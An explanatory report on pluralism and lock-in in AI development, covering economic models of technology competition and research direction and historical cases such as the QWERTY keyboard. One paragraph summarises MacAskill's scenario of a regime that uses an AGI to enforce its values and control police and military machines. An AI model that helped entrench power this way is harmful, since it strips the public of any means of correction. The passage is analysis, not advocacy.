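# Pluralism in AI Development and the Futures That Research Neglects

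## What pluralism in AI development means

Pluralism in AI development means that people build artificial intelligence by several technical methods, in many independent organisations, and for many purposes and sets of values. Present-day AI falls well short of that. Most of the money and talent goes into very large neural networks, and a few companies build the most capable ones. Critics of this concentration make three claims about it:

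- It crowds out other futures, because chips, researchers and investment that go to the dominant approach cannot also go to its rivals.
- A more plural ecosystem would lower the risk of lock-in, meaning that society gets stuck with one technology or one set of values.
- Some feasible paths for AI get very little attention.

Each of these claims could be true without the others. Concentration might crowd out other futures without doing harm, if those futures were worse than the one that remains. A world with hundreds of AI developers might still miss a good path if all of them overlook it. The claims are also hard to check as they stand, because writers use "pluralism" and "lock-in" in several senses, and "neglected" can mean little more than "unfashionable".

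### Why large neural models cost so much

A neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a number, called its weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training sets the weights automatically. A computer runs examples through the network, measures the error in the output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this an enormous number of times. A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of a text. A further stage, post-training, turns this predictor into a usable assistant, often using people's ratings of its answers.

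Most leading models share one network design, the transformer, which gives more weight to the relevant parts of its input. Larger networks and larger datasets have generally given better results, but both require more computation, which runs on specialised chips in data centres. *Trends in AI*, a running set of measurements by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

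The final training run is a small part of the cost of developing an AI model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about $5 billion of computing power for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. Spending has since risen a great deal. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost nearly $10 billion in a single quarter of 2026.

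Chip designers, funders and researchers have all organised their work around transformers. Together they sustain an AI paradigm, a shared way of building AI systems with its own methods, hardware, benchmarks and goals. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022) describe earlier paradigms, including the symbolic programs of the 1950s, which worked by explicit logic, and the expert systems of the 1980s, which stored specialists' knowledge and rules of thumb. They argue that several designs can usually serve the same purpose, as a car can run on petrol, steam or electricity. *Should attention be all we need?* (2022), however, describes a sense in the field that converging on a single approach to many problems is good for machine learning, partly because a shared design lets an advance in one area carry over to another.

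### Methods, developers, deployed systems and values

Methodological pluralism means that researchers seriously pursue several distinct technical approaches at the same time. Developer pluralism means that many independent organisations can build and run advanced AI. Variety among deployed systems means that the systems people use differ from one another. Its opposite is monoculture, where many people or institutions rely on the same or very similar systems and so are exposed to the same errors. Value pluralism means that AI systems reflect several legitimate sets of values rather than a single average of them.

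If ten companies each trained a transformer on much the same web text, post-trained it in much the same way and sold near-identical chatbots, the market would have developer pluralism but very little pluralism of any other kind. The real market somewhat resembles this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives twelve examples of language systems, from twelve developers in North America, Europe and Asia, and all twelve are large neural networks of the same broad type. Companies also have a financial reason to use the same method. If most development spending goes on finding out what works, as Epoch AI observes, a competitor who learns it from the leader could match the result for a fraction of the price. An eleventh company using the same method would benefit from this, but one using a different method would have to pay for its own exploration.

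In the reverse case, one company explores many methods. Google is a partial example. AlphaGo, the program from its DeepMind laboratory that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined deep learning with tree search, an older technique that works through possible sequences of moves. A monopolist with a big research division could in principle try more approaches than a crowded market of imitators. But one budget decision could end all of them, which is a reason to want many developers even if the variety of methods is what matters in the end.

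The number of products is also a poor measure of pluralism. Fifty firms might sell hiring tools that all send applicants' CVs to the same model. Whether separately built models differ enough to count as real variety is disputed. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* compares two rival accounts, one in which decisions converge as though a single model made them all, and another in which equally accurate models disagree so much that outcomes vary excessively.

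*Model Plurality* (Lu and Van Kleek, 2024) provides the most useful scheme for locating where variety is missing. Lu and Van Kleek divide the production of AI into data, architecture, training method and ecosystem, and ask at each level what keeps systems alike and what would make them differ. They criticize most work on pluralistic AI for trying to diversify the values within an individual model. They instead want models to differ enough from each other that new values can emerge, which no survey of existing opinion could supply.

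*Measuring What Matters* (2025), which proposes an AI Pluralism Index, instead defines pluralism as the power of affected people to shape a system's objectives, constraints and outcomes. The index scores each producer on participatory governance, inclusivity, transparency and accountability, weighted equally. This is a reasonable thing to measure, but the index rates producers one at a time and does not measure how many developers or methods exist, so a company with no competitors could score well.

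The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Pluralism* (2021) cites the philosopher Hasok Chang, who distinguishes two kinds of benefit from having several methods. Benefits of toleration arise when different practices each yield their own valuable results, and benefits of interaction arise when they yield something jointly. AlphaGo is a good example of interaction. Klinger and colleagues add resilience, since a field with alternatives can turn to them if the main design proves to have a serious defect. They also add inclusion, since a design that suits advertising, where data is abundant, may suit education badly.

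### Pluralism inside one model

Much of the technical work on value pluralism is called pluralistic alignment, which means training a model to serve people who disagree. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three forms of it. The question of whether a country should build nuclear power stations can illustrate all three.

- An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that a public considers acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if large parts of the population would agree with it.
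- A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from whatever perspective the user specifies, such as a school of political thought or a religious tradition.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some reference population would. If 60% of that population says yes, so does the model in 60% of its responses.

Distributional and Overton pluralism can conflict. A distributional model will rarely produce a minority view that an Overton model must always include, and it will often repeat a harmful opinion if that opinion is common. Sorensen and colleagues also present evidence that ordinary alignment training makes models less distributionally pluralistic. They gave models multiple-choice opinion questions before and after such training and measured the distance between the models' distribution of answers and that of real respondents, with zero meaning identical.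 For the larger of two LLaMA 2 models, the distance from Japanese respondents rose from 0.40 to 0.55, and from American respondents from 0.37 to 0.53. The distance rose in nearly all the comparisons. The models are several generations old, so the result is better evidence that alignment training can narrow a model's answers than that it still does so in current models.

Even if a developer built a model that was pluralistic in all these ways, somebody would still have to decide which answers are reasonable, which perspectives users may select and whose opinions form the reference population. Sorensen and colleagues raise each of these as a difficulty for their own definitions. If there is only one developer, it makes these decisions for everybody and can change them in the next release. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, calls variety in what a system produces "outcome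 pluralism" and authority over its categories, evidence and revision "procedural pluralism". A company can provide a lot of outcome pluralism without any procedural pluralism.

*Building AI for the pluralistic society* (Davani and Prabhakaran, 2025), by two Google researchers, asks which humans current systems learn from and argues for bringing diverse viewpoints into the development process. Even if Google did this sincerely and perfectly, the number of AI developers would stay the same. Companies can also invoke pluralism cynically. *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) uses the term "pluralistic value-washing" for superficial appeals to pluralism that hide an approach with a single set of values. Having many developers does not guarantee value pluralism either, because ten developers that imitate each other might all train their models towards the same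 average user.

### Technological lock-in and value lock-in

Technological lock-in occurs when a design stays dominant because switching has become too difficult or expensive, whether or not it is the best one. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, treats it as a stricter form of path dependence, in which a past choice makes the alternatives practically impossible to adopt. Expensive and long-lived infrastructure is one cause. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) adds coordination effects, sunk costs and organisational routines, which often matter more than technical superiority.

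Value lock-in occurs when one set of values, or one distribution of power, becomes fixed for a very long time. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, adopts a definition from Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Before a global value lock-in, powerful actors might end up with any of many different values, but afterwards they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever leave it. MacAskill concedes that the definition has no sharp boundary, since nobody can say exactly how much the range of values must narrow. The definition also covers rulers who could change course at any time but never will, a case that would be missed if lock-in meant having "no way out".

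A technology can become entrenched without entrenching any values. The QWERTY keyboard, for example, is an entrenched design that doesn't fix anyone's values. Similarly, developers can retrain a transformer towards different values while keeping the same chips and data centres. For an entrenched AI technology to entrench values too, it would have to consistently favour particular values or particular holders of power across its many uses. Enough people, or people with enough influence, would have to rely on it. And the usual sources of correction (dissenting users, rival systems, new generations, developers who change their minds) would have to become too weak to matter.

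*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of one way this could happen. In the model, a single AI adviser and N − 1 users try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each user makes noisy measurements and also takes in the adviser's estimate, with a degree of trust λ₂. The adviser's estimate draws on every user's opinion, with a weight λ₁ that represents the strength of its training on user preferences. Users treat the adviser as independent evidence, although its estimate already contains their own opinions, so they count those opinions twice. Each round trip from the adviser to the users and back multiplies confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If that product exceeds 1, this feedback grows exponentially and outweighs the new measurements, and the group is certain never to settle on the truth. The group does settle on the truth if the product is 1 or below. With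 100 users, the product exceeds 1 when λ₁ and λ₂ are both only slightly above 0.1, though the paper notes that people may trust less as the group grows.

The proof is sound for the model, but its relevance depends on how closely the model resembles life. Qiu and colleagues studied conversations with GPT and found sudden, lasting drops in the diversity of concepts in users' messages after new versions came out, though in some cases diversity rose over time. They also name forces that the model omits, such as fact-checking and AI abilities that do not derive from human opinion. Technological lock-in contributes only by keeping the same adviser in place while the loop runs.

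Giving each user a tailored assistant may not help. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models a "trust trap". In this model, an assistant that closely matches a person's present preferences earns their trust, so they use it more, and its growing influence holds them to the preferences it learned at the start.

MacAskill instead describes how one state or coalition could use its power to lock in values. In his scenario, it dominates the world after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks. The regime trains an AGI to enforce a constitution, gives it control of police and military machines, stores copies of its weights in many places, and periodically reloads the original to check that its successors have not drifted. This does not depend on technological lock-in, because the regime could replace its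 chips and model architecture every decade as long as each replacement passed the check.

### Describing an AI world

An AI world is a possible future, described by which AI systems exist, who controls them and what people use them for. Six dimensions cover most of the important differences between AI worlds. The table gives two contrasting positions on each dimension, and an AI world could combine entries from both columns.

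| Dimension | One possibility | Another |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical method | Large transformers for nearly everything | A mix of neural, symbolic and causal methods |
| Generality | One system for most tasks | Many specialised systems |
| Autonomy | Agents that act for days without supervision | Tools that advise a person who decides |
| Ownership | A few companies that sell access | Public bodies, cooperatives and small firms |
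| Geography | Development in two countries | Development in many regions and languages |
| Purpose | Automation of most human work | Specific needs, such as diagnosis or teaching |

Two options on each of six dimensions give 64 combinations, and most of these dimensions have more than two. Generality, for instance, is a matter of degree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, as general-purpose because people can adapt it to many tasks within biology. Ownership also has intermediate cases. A company may train a model alone and then release it as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

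The dimensions also constrain each other. If the best method is a single general model that costs billions of dollars, ownership will tend to be limited to those who can afford to build one. Purpose may be the easiest dimension to forget. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) calls for the field to support "multiple worthwhile approaches to multiple valuable goals", but a field could easily have many approaches to a single goal, if every laboratory tried a different method of building the same thing.

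### When a path counts as neglected

A path is neglected if it is feasible, potentially valuable, and studied less than those two facts would justify.

A research path that is impractical at one time can become feasible later. Klinger and colleagues recount that many of the main ideas behind deep learning go back to the 1950s and 1980s, but the hardware, software and data to use them at scale arrived only in the 2010s. Some of the crucial chips came from the video-games industry. A critic who thought large neural networks impractical in 1990 was right at the time. So a path that researchers once rejected for good reasons can become neglected later if those reasons no longer hold and nobody reconsiders it.

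An AI system is valuable only if it is valuable to particular people or institutions. A transparent medical system might be worth a great deal to hospitals even if it never topped a general benchmark.

Most arguments about neglect go wrong in judging how much research a path deserves, because a small share of research is weak evidence that it deserves more. Measures of thematic diversity, which track how many topics a field covers and how evenly, can show that a field has narrowed but not whether the narrowing was a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a temporary kind of pluralism, in which a scientific community keeps several lines of research open until it can identify the right one. On that view, some narrowing is a result of success. Researchers worked seriously on symbolic AI for decades, and deep learning then succeeded at tasks where symbolic AI had failed. Many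 of those who left the older approach judged it on the evidence, so it would be wrong to call it "ignored".

There is still a general reason to expect too little work on alternatives. A researcher who keeps a second-best technology alive puts in the effort, while most of the benefit goes to other people, perhaps decades later, if the dominant design runs into trouble. This is true of bad alternatives as well as good ones, so it doesn't show which ones deserve more work. That depends on whether anyone has tested the particular alternative with current hardware and data, what the test found, and whether the original objection to it still holds.

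## Economic models of how one technology displaces others

Economists have two main explanations of why a field might settle on one technology when another would serve as well or better. The first is that many technologies improve as more people use them, so an early lead can grow until no rival can catch up. The second is that companies and scientists earn little from research on technologies that will matter only later, so they do too little of it. Economists have built mathematical models of both explanations, which makes it possible to see which assumptions produce the result.

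### Arthur's model of adoption

The economist W. Brian Arthur's 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, set out the standard model of technological lock-in. Getting it published then took six years and 14 rewrites, according to IIASA, the Austrian research institute that issued the working paper.

In the model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Adopters arrive one at a time, each choosing A or B and keeping it. R-adopters naturally prefer A, S-adopters naturally prefer B, and the two types are equally common. Both technologies show increasing returns, meaning that each becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, for instance because experience leads to better designs.

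If n_A and n_B are the numbers of people who have already chosen each technology, the payoffs are:

| Adopter | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R | a_R + r × n_A | b_R + r × n_B |
| S | a_S + s × n_A | b_S + s × n_B |

Here a_R is larger than b_R, and b_S is larger than a_S. The values r and s are what each earlier adoption adds to the payoff. An R-adopter will abandon A once B pays more, which happens when

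n_B − n_A > (a_R − b_R) / r.

Likewise, an S-adopter will choose A over B when n_A − n_B > (b_S − a_S) / s. In both cases, the lead needed to change the adopter's choice equals the strength of their preference divided by the value added by each earlier adoption.

Suppose that everyone gets 10 units from their favourite technology and 8 from the other, and that each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. The critical lead is then 2 / 0.1 = 20. An S-adopter still chooses B when A is 20 ahead, but chooses A when it is 21 ahead. From then on both types choose A, and its lead keeps growing.

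Until that point, the lead depends only on which type of adopter happens to arrive next. Each R-adopter moves it one step towards A, and each S-adopter moves it one step towards B. A lead of d is equally likely to become d + 1 or d − 1, and the average of the squares of those two numbers is d² + 1. The square of the lead therefore grows by an average of one per adoption, so it takes an average of 21² = 441 adoptions for one of the technologies to get 21 ahead. If each earlier adopter added 0.2 instead of 0.1, a lead of 11 would be enough, and the average would fall to 121.

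One of the technologies will almost certainly take the whole market eventually, but even someone who knew all the payoffs could not predict which. The better technology has an advantage but can still lose. Suppose that S-adopters prefer B by only 1 unit, while R-adopters still prefer A by 2. Adopters would then be better off on average if everyone used A. S-adopters now choose A once it is 11 ahead, whereas R-adopters choose B only once it is 21 ahead. A therefore takes the market with probability 21/32, or about 66%, and B takes it otherwise.

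An inferior technology can also win without luck. Suppose that all adopters are alike, that A's payoff starts at 10 and rises by 0.1 with each adoption, and that B's starts at 9 but rises by 0.3. The first person chooses A, and so does everyone after. After 100 adoptions, A's payoff is 20. B's would have been 39 if the same 100 people had chosen it, but it is still 9 because nobody has. This version of the model is closest to the view of critics of the dominant AI paradigm, who believe that some alternatives would do better if they had received comparable investment.

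At that stage, a subsidy for B would change no one's choice unless it were worth more than 11 units. Arthur points out that a subsidy large enough to revive the losing technology may drive out the winner, so a government would struggle to keep both in use.

These results depend on returns that keep rising. Under diminishing returns, the leading technology becomes less attractive as it spreads, as hydroelectric power does when the best sites for dams run out. Adopters then turn to whichever technology is behind, and both survive. Both can also survive if the benefits of experience eventually run out. In Arthur's model, adopters choose only once, and nobody owns or promotes either technology. But AI companies promote their own models, and a user can change chatbots in minutes. Arthur's model better fits longer-lived commitments, such as data centres and careers.

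AI has several sources of increasing returns. Klinger and colleagues note that a design is expensive to create but cheap to copy, so developers can spread the initial cost over many copies, and that a design becomes more appealing as more people use it. Wide adoption also encourages investment in complements, such as skills and compatible software, which make the design more appealing still.

### Why researchers neglect alternatives

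In Arthur's model, adopters choose among technologies, but nobody decides what to invent. The economist Daron Acemoglu examines that decision in *Diversity and Technological Progress* (2011). A patent stops competitors from copying an invention, but it generally does not entitle the inventor to a share of the profits from someone else's substantial improvement. An inventor who improves a product already on sale earns money until someone makes such an improvement, but one who improves a technology with no market yet may lose out to a better version before earning anything.

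Both improvements give later inventors a better starting point. This benefit makes up much of the social value of improving the technology without a market, but the inventor receives none of it. Technological diversity is therefore partly a public good, because people benefit from it whether or not they helped to pay for it.

Acemoglu illustrates this with a scientist who divides their time between a current technology and an alternative over two periods. If x is the share of time spent on the current technology, the scientist's expected income is proportional to

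h(x) × [1 + (1 − p)(1 − v)] + h(1 − x) × p(1 − v).

The function h gives the probability of success for a given amount of time. The alternative replaces the current technology in the second period with probability p, and v is the probability that somebody else improves on the scientist's invention before then. The 1 in the square brackets is first-period income, which only the current technology can earn.

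For a numerical example, let h be the square root of the time spent, let p be 50%, and let each improvement raise quality by 20%. The scientist and a planner who wanted to maximise total output would then make very different choices:

| Probability that somebody else improves on the invention | Time the scientist spends on the alternative | Time the planner would choose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4% | 11% |
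| 90% | 0.2% | 12% |

In a faster-moving field, the scientist spends less time on the alternative even though it deserves slightly more. AI moves very fast, so this looks like a strong argument for supporting alternatives.

Acemoglu's full model is less favourable to that conclusion. The two-period example assumes that the first few hours on a neglected technology are extremely productive, so it is always worth spending some time on it. The full model drops this assumption. All the researchers work on current technologies, and moving a few of them to the successors raises long-run growth only if successors take over often enough. Given the model's limit on how easy successors are to improve, that means more often than researchers improve a given product. Neural networks improve every few months, while AI has changed paradigm only a few times since the 1950s. If the model applied literally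 to AI, moving researchers to alternatives would slow growth, though there might still be other reasons to do it, such as resilience.

Samuel Kortum, another economist, worked out a simpler version in *Comment on "Diversity and Technological Progress"* (2012). Suppose that an alternative is three times as easy to improve as the current technology and has about a 10% chance per year of replacing it. Suppose also that the discount rate is 5% and that each product would improve about once every five years if everyone worked on the current technology. Private researchers would then put a quarter of their effort into the alternative, while the planner would put all of it there. Private researchers again do too little work on the alternative, but here their research is more diverse than the ideal. Both models support more research on a promising successor, which is different from supporting variety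 for its own sake.

Kortum also doubts that the threat of being overtaken keeps people away from alternatives. He suggests that many alternatives, such as electric car batteries, lack a critical mass of researchers who can learn from each other. This is a conjecture, but it would matter for policy. A little money for each of twenty neglected approaches to AI would help if Acemoglu is right, but if Kortum is right, all twenty might fail for lack of scale, and it would be better to fund two or three.

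Acemoglu adds that researchers differ in their abilities, beliefs and tastes, and that some will work on an alternative even when it is unprofitable. A moderate amount of this diversity can raise growth. It also puts researchers in conflict with profit-maximising employers, who would rather they worked on the current technology. A university that lets people follow unfashionable interests may therefore provide a benefit that a company would have no reason to fund.

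### Crowding and racing

*On the Direction of Innovation* (Hugo Hopenhayn and Francesco Squintani, 2021) models a fixed number of researchers choosing among unsolved problems. It shows that private incentives can misdirect research even if inventors capture the full value of what they invent.

Suppose that one problem is worth 10 and another is worth 5. A researcher working alone has a 50% chance of solving either. Two researchers on the same problem have only a 60% chance of solving it, because they largely duplicate each other's work. If they split up, the total expected value is 5 + 2.5 = 7.5. If both take the more valuable problem, it is only 6. But each researcher can expect 3 from sharing the more valuable problem and 2.5 from working alone on the other problem, so both choose the more valuable one. Neither takes into account that most of their chance of winning comes from reducing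 the other's.

This bias towards crowded areas arises when extra researchers make less and less difference as an area fills up. If a 1% increase in researchers always raised the chance of discovery by the same percentage, competition would allocate them correctly. Hopenhayn and Squintani calculate that, for one standard distribution of problem values, the best allocation would produce up to about 20% more value than competition does. The loss can be much larger when researchers can move on to new problems, because competitors solve the best problems too soon and each success forces everyone else on that problem to bear the cost of switching.

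AI companies probably do duplicate each other's work, since they keep many of their experiments secret. However, the problems in this model are separate goals rather than rival methods of reaching the same goal, so crowding into language models would count as a bias only if it left other goals with too few resources.

*The direction of innovation* (2017), by Kevin Bryan and Jorge Lemus, identifies a different distortion, in which companies race to complete easy projects even when harder ones would be more valuable. Bryan, Lemus and Guillermo Marshall develop the idea in *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (2022), using the example of a vaccine and a drug for the same disease. The vaccine is worth 10 and the drug 6, but whichever comes second loses half its value, so the total is 13 if the vaccine comes first and 11 if the drug does. Yet if the drug is twice as quick to develop,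 a company that cares about being first has reason to start with it.

The strength of this temptation is proportional to

(N − 1) × (λ_B × π_B − λ_A × π_A),

where N is the number of companies, λ is the speed at which a company can develop each project, and π is its value if it comes first. A is the vaccine and B is the drug. With speeds of 0.1 and 0.2, the second bracket equals 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2. The distortion is zero for a single company and 1.8 for ten.

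Having more developers can therefore reduce the variety of methods they pursue. An eleventh AI company would face even more pressure than the first ten to choose whatever produces results soonest. Bryan and colleagues also warn that a large non-profit working on the long-term project could push companies further towards short-term ones. However, the formula assumes that all companies value the projects the same way. An organisation that wanted something else, such as a transparent medical system, might not join the race.

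Bryan and colleagues used data on pharmaceutical projects from the first six months of the Covid-19 pandemic to estimate the size of these distortions. They calculated that 74% more firms would have worked on vaccines under the socially best allocation. When they assumed that firms captured the full social value of their inventions, the figure fell to 10.2%. Racing therefore explained only a small part of the gap, and most of it arose because a vaccine's developer receives so little of the vaccine's value to society.

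The results of the two models of competition also can't simply be added together. Hopenhayn and Squintani acknowledge that the bias their model predicts may not arise under Bryan and Lemus's assumptions, in which researchers can switch projects without cost and never duplicate each other's work.

Patents and prizes may not correct the direction of research, because they reward only what somebody has invented. Bryan and Lemus argue that a policy would have to account for inventions that companies could have made but did not, and a government is unlikely to know much about those. Economists can think the market gets the direction wrong without thinking that officials would do better. *Distorted Innovation* (2023), for instance, assumes that competing companies and scientists are best placed to try new methods, even though the overall direction of their work can be systematically distorted.

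### Networks of scientists

A community of scientists can also settle on an inferior method, even when nobody is trying to make money. The philosopher Kevin Zollman models this in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). In his model, each scientist repeatedly uses whichever of two methods looks better, based on their own results so far and those of the colleagues they are connected to.

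Suppose the newer method is slightly better but does badly by chance in early experiments. If everybody sees those results, everybody may drop it, and then nobody produces the evidence that would correct the mistake. If each scientist sees only a few colleagues' results, some may keep using the new method long enough to find out that it is better. Strong initial beliefs can have the same effect, because a stubborn scientist won't give up after a few failures. But if the scientists are both stubborn and poorly connected, they may never agree on the better method. Zollman therefore values transient diversity, which lasts long enough for a fair test and then disappears.

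Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor tested a wider range of settings in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). They found that poorly connected communities did better only when the problem was hard to learn about because there were few scientists, the experiments were small and the methods were almost equally good. In easier cases, well-connected communities were about as reliable and reached the answer sooner.

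How often an AI idea gets tested depends on the scale of the test. Thousands of people can try an idea on a small model and compare results within days, so they will probably notice if it has a large advantage at that scale. Very few organisations can afford to test an alternative at the size of a leading model, and they may do so only once. A single disappointing run could end work on an approach that deserved another try.

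### The case for narrowing

Increasing returns are also a reason to want everyone to use the same technology. In the first example from Arthur's model, suppose 1,000 people have already adopted, split evenly between A and B. The next adopter gets 10 + 50 = 60 from their favourite. If all 1,000 had chosen the same technology, even someone who preferred the other one would get 8 + 100 = 108. In this model, narrowing is harmful only when the wrong technology wins. If A and B improve at the same rate, the loss from choosing the wrong one is small compared with the loss from a permanent split.

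Something similar may be true of AI. If two research communities each had half the chips, both might make less progress than one community with all of them. A shared design also lets everyone use the same software. If researchers have properly compared several approaches and one is much better, continuing to fund the others equally would be a waste.

In "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argues that AI researchers have repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into their systems, only for simpler methods with more computing power to outperform them. He cites chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where methods based on learning or search overtook specialised ones once enough computing power was available. He concludes that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". On this view, AI research narrowed because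 the alternatives were tested fairly and performed worse.

Sutton's argument is strongest against systems that rely on hand-written rules. It doesn't favour one general method over another, so it gives no particular support to transformers. It also implies that small-scale tests can mislead. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Rohin Shah, Alex Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind cite an example from computer vision, where transformers beat an older type of neural network only when the training dataset was much larger than the million images that had been standard. Anyone who compared the two on the standard dataset would have chosen the older design. Other designs might win at a scale where nobody has tried them.

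Shah and colleagues also expect the current paradigm to remain dominant because it has a large first-mover advantage. Companies have bought equipment for it and a workforce has trained in it, and a new paradigm could not use either as efficiently. They cite an estimate that the cost of training frontier systems grew 2.4-fold a year between 2016 and 2024, and note that the online education company Coursera had 6.8 million enrolments in AI courses in 2023.

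They also argue that continued progress weakens the incentive to fund anything else. Research on an unproven paradigm is riskier, takes longer to pay off and, if it succeeds, could make existing investments worthless. They acknowledge that a cheaper way to make progress becomes more valuable as frontier AI becomes more expensive, but on balance they expect the current paradigm to keep attracting the vast majority of research investment. That paradigm has continued to deliver progress since they wrote, as their argument requires.

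Finally, Shah and colleagues say they know of no alternative, even a nascent one, that comes close to competing with the current paradigm. They admit that this isn't decisive, since they can't know about everything in AI research and other fields have had many paradigm shifts. They also define the current paradigm very broadly, as any approach that scales up computation and data, uses learning and search, and benefits from better algorithms. A successor to the transformer could easily fit this definition. Their examples of real alternatives are systems that make minimal use of learning, and emulations of human brains.

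Arthur and Acemoglu would expect first-mover advantages and weak incentives in a case of lock-in. These conditions explain why the dominant paradigm will probably last, but not whether it deserves to. Only the lack of serious competitors is evidence that the field has narrowed efficiently, and it is ambiguous, because alternatives will look immature whether they are bad or have lacked investment.

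### When narrowing is inefficient

Narrowing is inefficient if moving some money and people from the dominant approach to an alternative would be expected to do more good. Measures of thematic diversity are not enough to determine whether it would.

If a better technology may never have got started, the most useful evidence would be how quickly the alternative improves with investment. Researchers would need to test it and the dominant approach at several sizes, with equal computing power and similar engineering effort. An alternative that performs worse at every size would still be a good candidate for more funding if the gap shrinks as size increases. If the gap widens, it probably isn't, unless it has another advantage, such as being easier to check.

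Acemoglu's argument holds only if there is a reasonable chance that the alternative will be needed and inventors could not profit from preparing it. Forecasts of where the current paradigm might run into limits would help assess the first condition. For the second, historians could trace how much later inventors gained from earlier work on unpopular methods and how much the original researchers earned. To test for overcrowding, economists would need to know how often laboratories repeat each other's experiments and how much an additional researcher contributes. Companies hold most of that information and have little reason to publish it.

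Acemoglu notes that even several cases in which more diverse research would have produced better results would not prove that it was the better choice beforehand. If funders reject fifty proposals that each have a 2% chance of success, they should expect one of those rejections to look like a terrible mistake later. A fair assessment has to use what they knew at the time and count the forty-nine failures they avoided.

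Bryan and colleagues could estimate a distortion in Covid-19 research because they knew what hundreds of firms had worked on before the pandemic and which projects each one chose during it. There was also wide agreement in advance that vaccines would be harder to develop than drugs and worth more to society. Nobody has comparable data for AI, and experts do not agree on which neglected approach, if any, is the equivalent of the vaccine. Repeating the analysis for AI would require records of the projects that laboratories considered and rejected, with estimates made at the time of what each might be worth.

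## Historical cases of technologies that narrowed early

Arthur's model shows that an inferior technology can win a market, but it does not show how often this happens. Economists have looked for real examples in the history of typewriters, nuclear reactors and cars, and computer scientists have added one from AI. The questions in each case are what the alternatives were, what decided the outcome, what kept the winner in place, whether the loser was better, and whether the lock-in ended.

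### The QWERTY keyboard

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), by the economic historian Paul David, made the standard English keyboard the most famous example of lock-in. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a patent on a typewriter in 1867. The metal arms that carried its letters jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession, and Sholes spent years rearranging the keys to reduce the jamming. The gun maker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873 and finished the layout.

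At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival designs were appearing, some with no typebars to jam. The Hammond and Blickensderfer typewriters used the "Ideal" keyboard, which had the letters DHIATENSOR in its home row, enough to spell more than 70% of English words.

In David's account, touch typing decided the outcome in QWERTY's favor. Its first users developed it in the late 1880s on Remington's QWERTY layout. Employers then wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most employers had. Typists could not easily relearn their skill, but manufacturers could cheaply rearrange their keys. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars therefore began to offer QWERTY as an option, although their machines had never needed it.

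David concluded that the industry had standardised on "the wrong system". Much of his evidence concerned a layout that did not exist in the 1890s. August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented it in the 1930s. According to David, US Navy experiments in the 1940s showed that retraining typists on Dvorak's keyboard would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work.

In *The Fable of the Keys*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak's keyboard and concluded that QWERTY was about as good as any alternative. *Typing Errors* (1996), their article for the magazine Reason, describes a Navy study that retrained 14 typists on Dvorak's keyboard. Their average speed rose by 75%, from 32 to 56 words per minute. Another 18 typists had extra training on QWERTY and improved by 28%.

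However, nobody knows how the Navy chose either group, and the study measured their progress differently. It compared the Dvorak group's first and last tests, but for the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. The QWERTY typists had already begun to improve during those first four tests, so averaging them cut the group's measured gain almost in half, according to a calculation in Reason. Correcting this would still leave the Dvorak group ahead, but with groups this small and poorly matched, the remaining difference means little. Dvorak also owned the patent, was the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies and, according to a later researcher, ran the experiment himself.

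This is a strong rebuttal of the claim that typists today would gain much by switching. It applies less to the 1890s, when the main rival was the Ideal keyboard. David gives no speed tests for that layout, only the argument from letter frequency. His explanation of how the market settled on one standard could be right even if that standard was a good one.

QWERTY remains dominant, although computer users can now change layouts in the settings. Children who have never learned to type have no old habit to unlearn, so at least some schools should want to teach a layout that made them 20–40% faster, as Apple once advertised. Few schools do, which suggests that the real advantage is small.

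### Light-water nuclear reactors

Most nuclear reactors need a coolant to carry heat away and a moderator to slow down neutrons so that they split more atoms. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both. Some other designs used heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, or graphite with a gas coolant. NEI Magazine's *Pressuring light water* reports that in the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate.

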